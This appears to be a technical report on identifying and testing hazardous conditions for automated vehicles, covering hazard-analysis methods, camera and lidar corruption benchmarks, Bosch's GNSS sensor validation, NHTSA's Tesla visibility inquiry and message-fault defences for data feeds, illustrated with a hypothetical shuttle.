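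The benchmark has 141 ordinary test images and 15 negative ones, including an aquarium and an upside-down street. A good system should detect that it cannot handle the negative images and mark its output for them as invalid, although it also gets credit for labelling the upside-down street correctly.

To measure a cluster's effect, the researchers sorted the images by whether the hazard was absent, slight or severe. They scored each group by the overlap between predicted and correct areas, averaged over the classes (mean intersection over union, or mIoU). The impact of a hazard is

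impact = 1 − min(mIoU_slight, mIoU_severe) / max(mIoU_absent, mIoU_slight)

One network scored 32.2 on images without overexposure, 23.5 with slight overexposure and 17.0 with severe overexposure. The impact of overexposure is the fraction of the score lost when it is severe, 1 − 17.0/32.2, or 47%. The impact was 34% for underexposure and 12% for windscreen hazards.

These figures are rough, because each group contains different street scenes. The same network scored 32.8 on severely blurred images and 31.0 on images without blur, presumably because the scenes differed and not because blur helped. The ranking of hazards by their effect on scores also changes between systems and versions of the test. In a later results table on the WildDash website, windscreen hazards cut the scores of three algorithms by 33% to 39%, while overexposure cut them by 7% to 15%. A team should therefore measure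 how each hazard affects its own network before deciding which conditions to collect first.

A network trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images from Central European cities, scored 63.8 on that set and 15.4 on the WildDash benchmark. Hazards explain only part of the drop, since WildDash also includes images from countries and cameras not represented in Cityscapes.

By the time of Zendel's thesis, the published checklist had grown to 1,470 entries. Finding images for them by hand is slow. *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Zendel, 2022) presented a larger version of WildDash, with more than 5,000 scenes, and experimental classifiers that search footage for frames with visual hazards. These classifiers need examples to learn from, so they should help most with hazards that are already fairly common in footage.

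### From a wrong manoeuvre back to its cause

CV-HAZOP follows light forwards into the camera and stops at the quality of the vision system's output, so it does not cover what the vehicle then does. In a dissertation written in collaboration with Volkswagen, Zhu works backwards from a dangerous manoeuvre to the conditions that could cause it, a method she calls scenario-based hazard and fault analysis (SHFA).

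She distinguishes three types of difficult condition: the presence or absence of something, such as faded lane markings; behaviour, such as a cyclist leaving the cycle lane; and an interaction, such as snow covering a traffic sign. Analysts record each condition in a fixed word order and label it with the function it affects (sensing, planning or acting). If a plastic bag drifts over the road and the vehicle brakes hard, the label is "sense", because the failure to recognise the bag came before the poor decision. The fixed wording makes duplicates easier to spot and lets a team compare its list with the vocabulary of its ODD.

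The analysis has three steps:

1. Analysts divide a driving scenario into phases according to what the vehicle should be doing, such as following its lane at constant speed. For each phase, they list relevant elements from six layers: the road and its signs, roadside structures, temporary changes, moving objects, the environment, and digital information.
2. They apply guide words such as "too late", "too little" and "falsified" to each intended manoeuvre. A look-up table translates the combinations, so "follow lane, too little" becomes "deviate from lane". They discard results that are impossible or harmless in that scenario.
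3. For each hazardous manoeuvre, they fill in a matrix with the scenario's elements as rows and the vehicle's functions as columns. In each cell, they ask whether the element could make that function fail and so produce the manoeuvre.

In Zhu's worked example, the vehicle passes a cyclist who has paused at the edge of the lane. The vehicle should keep its speed, so one error the analysts consider is an unnecessary stop, which is dangerous because another vehicle is following. They then look for possible causes. The road slopes up to a bridge, and radar reflections from the slope could create a phantom object. The cyclist is touching a bike rack, so the software might mistake the two for a single object blocking the lane. If the cyclist waved, the planner might predict that the cyclist would return to the middle of the lane. All three causes can occur without an unusual event, and a search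 for bad weather would miss them.

### Four workshops

Zhu tried the method with 16 developers and test engineers in four workshops between July and September 2022. Each workshop was planned to last two and a half hours, including training, for a total of 40 person-hours. The participants analysed ten scenarios from 192 minutes of video recorded during a manual drive through Hamburg. Zhu chose scenarios in which the vehicle interacted with at least one object and changed its behaviour at least once.

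The experts identified 122 conditions, which she sorted into eight clusters.

| Cluster | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Features or status of objects | 29 | A parked vehicle with an open door |
| Behaviour of road users | 25 | A lorry lowers its loading ramp onto the road |
| Ambiguous traffic guidance | 19 | Remnants of yellow lane markings |
| Occlusion | 18 | A roadworks barrier partly hides a pedestrian |
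| Road condition | 11 | A slippery road |
| Atmosphere | 9 | Vehicle exhaust |
| Fixed roadside structures | 6 | Bare trees in autumn |
| Connectivity | 5 | An unstable mobile network |

Most of the conditions affect sensing. Zhu suggests this is partly because sensing comes before planning, so a perception error can explain a bad plan and leave fewer causes to look for in the planner. Moving objects and temporary road changes produced the most entries, and digital information produced the fewest. Zhu says the experts' backgrounds may have influenced this distribution.

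The feedback was mostly favourable. Participants called the method clear, systematic and good at finding conditions that involve behaviour. But one said it was sometimes hard to know when a scenario was finished, and another found the method very complicated for a simple situation. A third worried about the effort of analysing many scenarios that share the same conditions. Several wanted a separate training session beforehand. Zhu agrees about the training but defends the extra work, arguing that conditions come from scenarios and that the preparation makes the results traceable.

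Her fourth workshop raises some doubt about that defence. Six experts applied the full method to one scenario and found 20 conditions, in sessions scheduled for 100 minutes. They then used the matrix alone, without a scenario, and found 43 in a session scheduled for 20 minutes. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 100 minutes included time spent learning the method and the experts were warmed up by the second session. The counts also ignore how detailed each condition is, and the catalogue in the dissertation's appendix includes entries as vague as "adverse weather". Still, a team with one afternoon would do well to start with the matrix and save the full analysis for its most dangerous manoeuvres. One participant asked for roughly this order, with brainstorming first and narrowing down afterwards.

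Zhu names two main limits. The first is that no analysis of an open world can prove its list complete, so she proposes judging sufficiency by how much of the ODD the analysed scenarios cover. The second is that the last step depends on expert judgement, which is qualitative and open to bias. To compensate, she built software that reconstructs scenarios from test drives in which a safety driver had to take over. This can reveal difficulties that no expert suggested, but only ones that a test vehicle has already encountered. She also developed a way to insert listed conditions into test scenarios.

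### Failure modes, control loops and ontologies

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways each component can fail, then trace the effects upwards through the system. For the shuttle, they might write "washer pump does not run", followed by "dirt stays on the lens". This method finds the broken pump but can miss mud on the lens of a shuttle built without one. ISO 21448 includes a similar worksheet for functional insufficiencies. Zhu considers it useful for linking insufficiencies, triggering conditions and hazardous behaviour, but says it offers no guidance on finding the triggering conditions.

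System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts draw the system as controllers that issue commands and receive feedback, then ask when it would be unsafe for a command to be missing, wrong or badly timed. They then work out how this could happen. For example, the shuttle might fail to turn away from a closed street because its closure list is out of date and the software treats the street as open. STPA suits this kind of problem because the diagram includes the closure feed as a source of feedback, even though the feed has nothing to do with light or lenses.

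ISO 21448 recommends STPA for identifying triggering conditions. Zhu objects that STPA gives too little guidance on how much detail the diagram needs, and that countless scenarios could explain a missing braking command, so experts end up brainstorming an arbitrary few. She suggests adding her matrix to STPA at that point. Her comparison rests on argument rather than a trial in which separate groups used STPA and SHFA on the same vehicle, and she is the author of SHFA.

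Another approach uses an ontology, a formal description of kinds of things and the relations between them. Zhu cites a 2022 method by Xing and colleagues that uses one to identify triggering conditions for perception. In principle, software can use these relations to propose combinations that would be tedious for people to list, such as every object that could hide every type of sign. But like a taxonomy, an ontology covers only what somebody has entered.

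Software could also take over parts of SHFA. Zhu thinks the first two steps suit automation because they follow fixed taxonomies and a finite set of manoeuvres. A language model might also generate candidate entries for the matrix in the third step, but someone who knows the vehicle would have to check whether each cause is real.

### Does the list depend on who is in the room?

Guide words may only give structure to what the participants already know, so two groups could produce quite different lists for the same vehicle. Experience with CV-HAZOP gives this worry some support. Vision experts interpreted its entries differently until the wording was made stricter, and even then the experts disagreed about some images.

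Zhu's workshops cannot show how much the results depend on who takes part, because no two groups analysed the same scenario. Only 15 of the 122 conditions came up in more than one scenario. Zhu takes this as a sign that the method draws out what is specific to each scene, but the groups' different interests could also explain it. The third workshop produced 42 conditions and the second produced 26, from three scenarios each. The third had four participants instead of three, a mixture of developers and testers, and more help with the guide words, so the reason for its higher count is unclear.

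The starting material affects the list at least as visibly as the experts do. The appendix to Zhu's dissertation has 146 rows, including sun glare and roadside infrastructure that sends incorrect information, which is close to the shuttle's stale closure list. It omits a dirty lens and a flooded road, although her wording rules could describe both and her sample vocabulary even includes "splash". The experts were probably watching video from a drive on which neither happened, and thinking more about the street than about the camera. CV-HAZOP has the opposite bias. Its model includes the lens, so it covers mud on the lens, but it has no place for a closure list, which arrives by radio and never passes through the lens.

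It would therefore make sense to run a HAZOP on the shuttle's camera and STPA on the closure feed, and to use Zhu's matrix for the streets on its route. Two groups should analyze at least one of those streets separately. Their combined list will be longer, and the overlap between their results gives the operator a first indication of how much both groups have missed.

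## How are the ways a sensor can degrade listed and tested?

Hazard analysts may list a condition such as "mud covers half of the glass". To test it, a team has to know how the mud changes the sensor's data. Engineers have good lists of such effects, at least for cameras, but they know much less about how often each one occurs and how severe it gets.

### From the air to the processor

Sensor data can degrade in the medium between the sensor and the scene, on the sensor's outer surface, inside the device, or during processing, with typical effects at each stage.

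| Location | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Fog lowers contrast with distance; low sun washes out part of the image | Fog, spray and dust produce false nearby points and hide distant objects | Fog has little effect; heavy rain weakens echoes |
| Surface | Dirt, drops and ice hide or blur part of the image; scratches add lines | Dirt blocks pulses in some directions and leaves a gap | Wet snow on the cover absorbs the signal |
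| Device | Dead pixels; a turned bracket shifts everything sideways | A failed laser removes a line of points | A turned antenna gives objects the wrong bearing |
| Processing | Failed colour correction leaves fringes around objects | A filter for raindrops also removes thin objects | A filter for clutter also removes stationary vehicles |

The location of the problem matters when a vehicle relies on one sensor to compensate for another. Mud on the shuttle's camera doesn't affect its lidar, but fog degrades both. A team that only degrades one sensor at a time will therefore overestimate how much the second sensor helps in fog. The location also affects how long the problem lasts. Rain stops by itself, but a loose bracket can drift for months without any single image looking wrong.

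### A failure list for the camera

In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) applied failure mode and effects analysis to a car's front camera. They divided the camera into a lens, a body, a colour filter, an image sensor and an image signal processor, the chip that turns raw readings into a finished picture. They then searched the literature for failures that the analysis had missed.

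The resulting list has 26 failures. Each entry names the component, its input, its output, and whether the camera then delivers an altered image or none. Ice has two entries because ice on the lens alters the image, while ice in the body can stop the camera. Dirt may be outside the lens, where a cloth removes it, or inside, where removal can take a specialist. Some entries would be hard for a driver to guess. For example, a lidar's laser can damage a camera's sensor and leave bright lines across every later image, although the researchers consider this very rare.

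This kind of analysis usually ends by ranking failures by probability and severity. Ceccarelli and Secci could not do this because they found no reference data to support credible ratings. They found a known remedy for almost every individual failure, but no approach that dealt with the whole set.

Because the list starts from the camera's parts, it has no entry for fog or spray in the air. It covers misalignment only as a shifted image, a possible effect of wind, which the researchers left out of their experiments as very rare for a vehicle camera. A HAZOP of the shuttle identifies a far more ordinary cause of the same shift, a car-wash brush.

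### What the failures do to detectors

Ceccarelli and Secci wrote software to imitate 15 of the failures, with 130 versions in total. They blurred images at 25 strengths, changed the brightness by ten different amounts, and laid pictures of dirt, scratches, raindrops, ice or condensation over the scene. They omitted failures that produce no image and those whose effect could take many forms.

The researchers applied each version to street scenes from KITTI and ran six car detectors on the results. Four of the detectors use one camera. The other two use a stereo pair, and the researchers altered only one image in each pair. They scored the detectors by average precision, which is the mean of the best precision (the share of detections that are correct) available at each of 40 levels of recall (the share of cars found). A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box by at least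 70%.

These are the scores of one single-camera detector, ResNet50, which reached 88% on unaltered images.

| Alteration | Versions | Average score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt on the lens | 36 | 86% | 78% |
| Scratched lens | 16 | 82% | 60% |
| Raindrops on the lens | 5 | 67% | 21% |
| Uncorrected colour fringes | 4 | 29% | 7% |

The shuttle's seemingly reassuring dirt figures depend on which 36 pictures of dirt the researchers used, since a few specks barely affect a detector but mud can hide half of the street. The gap between the average and worst scores for raindrops is more informative because it shows how much the result varies within a single named condition. An entry that reads "raindrops on lens: tested" is therefore of little use without the size and number of the drops.

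How bad an image looks to a person is also a poor guide to how well a detector will perform on it. With the colour removed, all four single-camera detectors scored below 10%, though people easily find cars in black-and-white photographs. At a medium level of blur, no detector scored above 60%, even though the vehicles were still easy to see. Two hundred black pixels scattered over the image, which a person would notice at once, had little effect on any detector.

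In a second experiment, the researchers tested a self-driving program with a single front camera in the CARLA simulator. They ran 150 trips with clean images and 150 with each of 17 failures, 2,700 in all, and stopped a trip at the first collision. The program had four collisions with clean images and five with one dead pixel, a difference too small to be meaningful. Blur, noise, condensation, a broken lens and a completely black image gave the worst results.

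Even with the black image, some trips on straight roads succeeded because the car drove ahead and nothing was in the way. A pass may therefore mean only that the route was easy. Most collisions happened in turns, so a team should test a soiled lens on bends and at junctions before testing it on straight roads.

The researchers altered every image from the start of a trip to its end. But a lorry can throw mud at the shuttle mid-manoeuvre and change the input within a fraction of a second. Testing for that requires a run that starts with a clean lens and adds the mud partway through a turn.

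### Corruption benchmarks

Researchers call an artificial alteration of this kind a corruption, and a corruption benchmark is a fixed set of corruptions that anyone can run. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set whose design later benchmarks followed. It applies 15 corruptions to the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection for image classification. The corruptions are types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage such as heavy compression, each at five severity levels. Under the benchmark's rules, competitors should not train on these corruptions.

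Some corruptions are harder than others for every network, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If E(s, c) is the network's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and A(s, c) is AlexNet's, the corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [A(1, c) + … + A(5, c)]

A network's corruption error for one type of corruption, CE(c), is the sum of its error rates across five severity levels divided by the sum of AlexNet's. For example, if a network's error rates in fog are 20, 25, 30, 40 and 55%, which add up to 170, and AlexNet's add up to 340, the network's corruption error for fog is 170/340, or 50%. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions.

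A network can achieve this just by being better on clear images, so the relative version of the measure first subtracts the clean error rate from every term. If the network's clean error is 10% and AlexNet's is 40%, the sums fall to 120 and 140, and the ratio rises to 86%, which removes most of the apparent advantage in fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich found this pattern in real classifiers, which improved a great deal between AlexNet and the much later ResNet but hardly changed in relative robustness.

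Later benchmarks carried the idea over to driving and to lidar. In *Robo3D* (2023), Kong, Liu and colleagues defined eight lidar corruptions at three severities, including fog, wet ground, missing beams and crosstalk between sensors. Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, defined 27 for cameras and lidar and applied them to three data sets, one of which became nuScenes-C. Camera-only detectors proved extremely vulnerable to corrupted images, and detectors that combine a camera with lidar were more robust. (A separate project, RoboBEV, also has a set called nuScenes-C, with eight camera corruptions, so scores on the two are not comparable.)

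*MultiCorrupt* (2024), by Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, lists ten corruptions for systems that fuse camera and lidar data. They include a missing camera and misalignment between the two sensors in space or time. Misalignment affects how the data fit together more than the data themselves.

Models that answer questions about a driving scene in words have since been tested the same way. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 such models with clean images, under 15 types of image corruption, and with no image at all. The models often gave plausible answers even when the image was degraded or missing, apparently by using general knowledge and hints in the question. This makes it harder to detect a blocked camera from a drop in the quality of the answers.

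An average score can hide poor performance on the one corruption that matters. If a detector makes half as many errors as the reference on seven corruptions and twice as many on the eighth, its mean error ratio is 69%, well below the reference's 100%. If the eighth is lens dirt, the detector is a bad choice for the shuttle despite its better average. An operator should read the separate scores and ignore those for conditions that the ODD excludes.

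### How thick is level 3 fog?

A severity level is useful to the operator only if it corresponds to something measurable. The shuttle's ODD permits fog down to an optical range of 100 metres, and the operator cannot tell from "level 3" whether the fog has reached that limit.

For driving images the conversion is possible, because the data usually include distances. A common function for adding fog mixes each pixel with the colour of the fog:

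foggy pixel = t × clear pixel + (1 − t) × fog colour, where t = exp(−3d/V)

Here d is the distance to the object and V is the optical range. At V = 100 m, 22% of the light from an object 50 m away gets through, and the rest of the pixel is fog. A lidar pulse has to travel the 50 m twice, so only about 5% of it gets through, assuming that fog weakens infrared light as much as visible light. ImageNet's photographs have no distance data, so the fog in ImageNet-C is a cloud pattern laid over the whole image. It is equally thick in front of near and far objects, and its levels have no equivalent in metres.

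### Does artificial damage predict real damage?

Evidence is mixed on whether tests with simulated degradation predict how a system handles the real thing, and the results depend heavily on how closely the simulation follows the physics. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 image classifiers under more than 200 test conditions. Robustness to artificial corruptions did little to predict robustness to natural changes, such as newly collected photographs. But these natural changes were mostly differences in what the photographs showed and how people had gathered them, so the finding is less relevant to mud or fog.

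In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021), Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues collected 1,000 photographs that were blurred when taken, and found that methods which helped with artificial blur also helped with real blur. In *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2021), Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues calculated how fog would change each recorded lidar pulse. Detectors trained on the altered recordings did better in real fog than detectors trained only on clear weather.

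Training a network on one kind of corruption may not help it with another. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Temme and colleagues trained networks on distorted images. The networks beat people on the distortion they had trained on but did badly on others, even ones that looked similar. Training on black-and-white speckle, for example, did not prepare a network for uniform noise.

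The experiments on camera failures are consistent with this but add little evidence. The simulated driver had trained on images with blur, noise, missing pixels and altered colours. It handled dead pixels well, but blur and noise caused some of its worst failures. The training may still have helped, since Ceccarelli and Secci had no version trained without those images for comparison. Among the detectors, the one trained with random brightness was slightly more robust to changes in brightness, but the researchers rightly say this is not enough to settle the question.

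For the shuttle, a sensible order is to use artificial mud to find which positions and amounts do the most harm, then put real mud on a real lens and repeat the worst cases on a closed track. If the scores for real and artificial mud do not match, the team should correct the artificial mud before generating training images with it. Dozens of real recordings may be enough for this comparison, although they would be far too few to train on.

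### A production example

Bosch's *SOTIF strategy for the validation of a GNSS based vehicle localization sensor* describes how the company cleared a sensor for sale, which few companies do. The sensor calculates a car's position from satellite signals, motion sensors, wheel speeds and corrections received over a mobile link. The dangerous event is a position error that exceeds a set limit without a timely warning. For motorway use, a carmaker might set the limit at 2 to 4 metres, allow 5 to 10 seconds for the warning, and accept one such event every 10,000 to 1,000,000 hours.

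Bosch's engineers keep a catalogue of triggering conditions. They draw its entries from a classification of error sources, customers' requirements, the operational design domain, the design, and incidents with comparable products. They class a condition as nominal if they expect it at least once in 100 hours, and as exceptional otherwise.

The dividing line is based on the size of the test programme, which Bosch assumes will cover more than 1,000 representative hours. In 1,000 hours, a condition that occurs once every 100 hours should turn up about ten times, while one that occurs once every 1,000 hours has a 37% chance of not turning up at all.

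Test drives cover the nominal conditions. The car carries a reference system that should be at least ten times as accurate as the sensor, and the routes vary in weather, traffic and road type. Engineers add special cases such as aquaplaning, emergency braking, and driving with a roof box or a trailer. Directly confirming a rate of one event in 100,000 hours would take well over 100,000 hours of driving, so Bosch instead fits a statistical distribution to the largest errors observed and extrapolates to the error limit. Engineers also examine each outlier below the limit and have to argue why it could not have grown into a dangerous error.

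The extrapolation assumes that the recorded hours represent the sensor's behaviour. It cannot account for a cause that did not occur during those hours, which is why Bosch also uses simulation and a fault tree.

The simulations cover degraded conditions, such as lost satellite signals, reflections from buildings and poor correction data. Engineers take the most demanding drives and add random imperfections to each input, trying thousands of combinations if necessary, because nobody can tell in advance which combination will disrupt the software most. They draw the imperfections from distributions measured in the laboratory or specified by the supplier. The method is good at finding bad combinations of known imperfections, but it will miss an imperfection larger than those distributions include.

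For triggers too rare to drive into, such as a storm in the upper atmosphere or an unannounced satellite manoeuvre, the engineers draw a fault tree. They start with the dangerous position error and work down to the triggers that could cause it. Each trigger gets an estimated rate and a probability that the sensor's monitors catch it. If a storm disturbs the signal once in 10,000 hours and the monitors miss 1% of such storms, the storm contributes one dangerous event per million hours. (These numbers are illustrative.)

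Estimates for rare events are often weak, and Bosch gives each estimate a confidence rating. When a trigger is important in the tree but poorly understood, engineers inject it into the sensor and check whether the monitors respond as assumed. If they don't, the engineers revise the tree. This focuses testing on the triggers for which a wrong guess would do the most damage, and any team with a list of rare conditions could use the same method.

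Bosch states a target of one dangerous event in 100,000 hours for a 3-metre limit, but does not publish the rates that the three methods produced. It also acknowledges that a sensor that warns whenever its position is uncertain would be safe but not useful, so the engineers measure both how often the position is dangerously wrong and how much of the time a reliable position is available.

The shuttle's camera is harder to test than a position sensor, which engineers can check against a better instrument. The camera's perception network has to find every pedestrian, cyclist and kerb, and nobody has a reference system that records all of them correctly in fog.

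### Noticing the degradation while driving

Testing can establish that a network fails behind mud or in glare, but the vehicle also has to detect these conditions on the road. A camera that sends nothing or an entirely black image is easy to detect. A half-soiled lens is manageable, because the dirt stays in the same place in the image while the street moves. Fog and glare are difficult, because when the network detects no vehicle, the road may be either empty or obscured.

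NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's camera-only driver assistance, sold as "Full Self-Driving", can detect degraded camera performance and warn the driver. Tesla introduced software to do this when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. NHTSA opened the inquiry in October 2024 to examine whether the system reacted appropriately to reduced visibility. By March 2026, when NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles, it had narrowed the alleged defect to a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. According to Electrek (2026), an engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency closes a case or presses for a recall.

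NHTSA found that in the nine crashes, the software either failed to detect the degradation or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's replies revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, in which the system had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla had started work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the one fatal crash. Based on its analysis, Tesla said the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars.

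The figures do not show how often the software fails, because NHTSA gives no count of the drives through glare or fog that ended safely. The agency also believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting. It is looking at six more recent incidents.

A team could use two of the 24 items in NHTSA's July 2 information request as a form for any sensor. In item 7, NHTSA asks Tesla to sort reduced-visibility conditions by what the system does in them. The shuttle entries here are illustrative. Since the shuttle has no driver to take over, it has to stop instead.

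| Response to the condition | What Tesla has to supply | Shuttle entry |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises it and carries on | The conditions, for each generation of sensors and software | Light rain |
| Recognises it and hands over | The severity that triggers the handover; times to recognition, decision, alert and disengagement; any braking or steering | Blocked lens |
| Cannot recognise it | The conditions | A thin film of grease over the whole lens |

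In item 8, NHTSA asks Tesla for the farthest distance at which the system detects an object, the farthest at which it can identify the object, and the accuracy of its speed measurements, all in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare. Where Tesla has no measurements, it must supply comparable test data or explain what it expects and why.

The times and distances have to be judged together. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second (67 mph), and low sun appears over a crest when a stopped vehicle is 90 metres ahead. If the system takes one second to recognise the glare and half a second to alert the driver, 45 metres remain. Hard braking from that speed takes about 56 metres, even for a driver who reacts instantly. The alert comes too late even though it took only 1.5 seconds, so the system would have to start slowing the car before it was sure of the glare.

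The last row of the table is the most valuable and the hardest to fill in. A team can start by feeding its detector every corruption on its list, at every severity, and recording which ones harm the driving without triggering an alert. Making the detector more sensitive leaves fewer entries in that row but also causes false alarms and needless braking. NHTSA asks about this trade-off and about how many examples of fog, glare and dust the detector's training and test data contain.

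How the car warns the driver about a degraded sensor also matters. In response to an earlier investigation of Autopilot, Tesla said that when poor camera visibility cancelled cruise control, the car showed a message, sounded a chime and slowed down. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why Tesla made that decision and what tests, if any, supported it.

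Tesla's answers were due on August 12. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight items, but not for items 7 and 8. By early December no answer to either had become public, and NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation. The completed form may never become public, since Tesla asked the agency to keep its submission confidential during the earlier phase, arguing that details of how the system behaves in reduced visibility would help competitors.

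## How are stale, late and missing data feeds listed and tested?

When the closure server hangs, the fault is in a stream of messages, so every sensor on the shuttle still works and the street looks normal. Engineers have an arguably complete list of seven or eight faults that can affect message streams, whereas no list of weather conditions could be complete.

### A short list of message faults

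EN 50159, a European standard for safety-related railway communication, derives its list step by step. The 2010 text, as the Dutch standards body NEN (2010) issued it, starts from the ordered set of messages that a receiver should get within a given time. An analyst compares this with the messages that actually arrive:

- If there are too many, an expected message has come twice (repetition) or a foreign one has joined the stream (insertion).
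- If there are too few, at least one message is missing (loss).
- If the number is right, the messages may be in the wrong order, one may be late (delay), its content may have changed (corruption), or the receiver may be mistaken about who sent it (masquerade).

The list is short because it covers effects at the receiver, not their causes. The standard's examples of causes range from broken wires to magnetic storms, and more could always be added. But any cause has to change at least one of a few properties of a message: whether it arrives, how often, when, in what order, from whom and with what content. Nobody can write a similar list of everything in a street scene that could affect a neural network's output.

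The message list is useful because the sender can help the receiver check each property, for instance by attaching a number computed from the content. A camera image of a foggy street comes with no such check, so a list for cameras with the single entry "the image is not what it should be" would be complete but useless.

Other standards have longer lists, but mostly because they divide the same faults more finely, so they don't seem to undermine the claim to completeness. IEC 61784-3, for industrial networks, has eight entries according to OPC Foundation's *5.3 Safety measures*, because it lists wrong addressing separately. AUTOSAR's *E2E Protocol Specification* (2024), which standardises how vehicle software protects messages from end to end, has eleven. It adds information that differs between receivers, information that reaches only some of them, and a blocked channel. For any one receiver,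 these amount to corruption, loss, and loss or delay, respectively. The railway standard's new edition, CENELEC's *EN 50159:2026* (2026), reached formal approval in May 2026, and its 2025 draft keeps the derivation.

The list covers only what happens between sender and receiver. If a clerk at the city's roads department enters the wrong street, the message can arrive on time and intact and still be wrong. NEN calls for a separate analysis of each project, since the list gives no probabilities. NEN's rough guide rates only corruption as needing strong countermeasures on a fixed network inside one vehicle, but it gives all seven items on the list that rating on a public mobile network, like the one that carries the shuttle's closures.

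### Defences and what they miss

The sender adds a few fields to each message for the receiver to check. A sequence counter is a running number, and a time stamp records a moment such as the time of sending. A checksum is a number computed from the content, which the receiver recomputes and compares. An identifier names the sender or the intended receiver. A timeout needs no extra field, because the receiver raises an alarm when it has waited too long.

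| Fault | Example in the closure feed | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | An altered character closes the wrong street | Checksum |
| Repetition | The 9:00 list arrives again at 9:20 | Sequence counter or time stamp |
| Wrong order | The 9:10 list arrives before the 9:05 list | Sequence counter or time stamp |
| Loss | The 9:10 list never arrives | Sequence counter, timeout |
| Delay | The 9:10 list arrives at 9:40 | Time stamp, timeout |
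| Insertion | A practice list from a test server slips in | Sender identifier, sequence counter |
| Masquerade | The shuttle takes another server's list for the city's | Identification procedure; cryptography against attackers |
| Wrong addressing | The shuttle gets another town's list | Receiver identifier |

A receiver cannot tell from a sequence counter alone that a feed has stopped, because the gap in the numbers appears only when the next message arrives. It can also miss a long gap if the counter is short. An 8-bit counter restarts at 0 after 255, so if exactly 256 messages in a row are lost, the next one has the number the receiver expects. At ten messages a second, that gap lasts almost 26 seconds.

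Software can detect lost or late data by checking at regular intervals whether anything new has arrived. AUTOSAR warns that loss and delay may go undetected if these checks don't run periodically, and it limits its protection to data that the receiver expects at more or less regular intervals. If the server for the closure feed sends a list only when a closure changes, an hour of silence may mean that nothing has changed or that the server has failed. The operator should therefore have the server send the current list every minute, even if nothing has changed.

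These faults are much easier to test than fog. A small program between the server and the shuttle can delay, drop, duplicate or alter messages as often as the team likes. Eight faults on each of the shuttle's three inputs (camera, lidar and closures) make 24 basic tests, which the team can repeat with different durations and in combination.

A test also has to check what the system does after it detects a fault. In the OPC Foundation's design for industrial machines, the receiver discards a faulty message. If errors become too frequent, it stops passing on real values and supplies safe substitutes, along with a signal that it has done so. For the shuttle, an empty closure list would be the most dangerous substitute, even though it looks like a natural default, because it means every street is open. It is safer to treat every street ahead as possibly closed and stop at the next suitable place.

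### How old is too old?

Data age is the time between the moment a datum was true and the moment the system uses it. A datum is stale when its age exceeds a set limit. For the position of an object, a team can derive the limit from speed:

position error = relative speed × data age

If the shuttle drives at 10 m/s towards a parked van, a 0.5-second-old measurement of the van's position relative to the shuttle is wrong by 5 metres. If the van is also driving towards the shuttle at 10 m/s, the error is 10 metres. A team that can tolerate an error of 1 metre therefore needs data no older than 0.1 seconds in the first case and 0.05 seconds in the second.

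The shuttle's 0.1-second limit on the age of its data is hard to meet with a sensor that delivers ten measurements a second. If each measurement reaches the software 0.04 seconds after capture and stays in use until the next arrives 0.1 seconds later, it is 0.14 seconds old when it is replaced. The shuttle would exceed the limit in every cycle, even with nothing wrong.

The shuttle can correct for the distance it has travelled since the measurement, which removes the error for the parked van. For moving objects, the error from their own movement remains. With a 1-metre tolerance, the data can therefore be about 0.67 seconds old for a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s, 0.2 seconds for a cyclist at 5 m/s and 0.1 seconds for a car at 10 m/s. The fastest object that the shuttle's ODD allows on the street sets the strictest limit.

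For the closure feed, speed is irrelevant and the tolerable age depends on how often streets close. If new closures on the route occur at random at an average rate of λ per hour, a list that is *a* hours old is missing at least one with probability

P = 1 − exp(−λa)

With one new closure every 50 hours, λ is 0.02 per hour, and an hour-old list is incomplete about 2% of the time. To keep the risk at 1%, the list must be no more than 30 minutes old. During a street festival with two new closures an hour, an hour-old list is incomplete 86% of the time, and keeping the risk at 1% requires a list no more than 18 seconds old. A single limit for the whole year would be too strict on most days or far too loose on the few busy ones.

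The calculation counts only new closures, since missing a reopening just makes the shuttle take a detour. It also leaves out planned closures, because the city can publish them in advance with a start time, so even an old list can contain them.

A 30-minute limit would have helped on the morning when the shuttle, using an hour-old list, turned into a closed street. Workers closed the street 20 minutes after the server sent that list, and the alarm would have come ten minutes later, half an hour before the wrong turn. During those ten minutes, though, the shuttle could have driven into the street without any warning. The limit also defines "stale" in the shuttle's ODD, which lets the shuttle use a stale feed only to finish its current trip.

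### The frozen frame

Suppose the shuttle's camera software hangs and keeps delivering the last image it captured. The image is out of date but otherwise normal. It is sharp and well lit, and shows an ordinary street, so nothing in it would trigger a monitor that detects unusual images by comparing them with the training data.

A check for frozen frames therefore needs information beyond the content of a single image, such as a message counter. AUTOSAR's protocol distinguishes between receiving no new message and receiving a new message with an old counter, but treats both as a lack of updated data.

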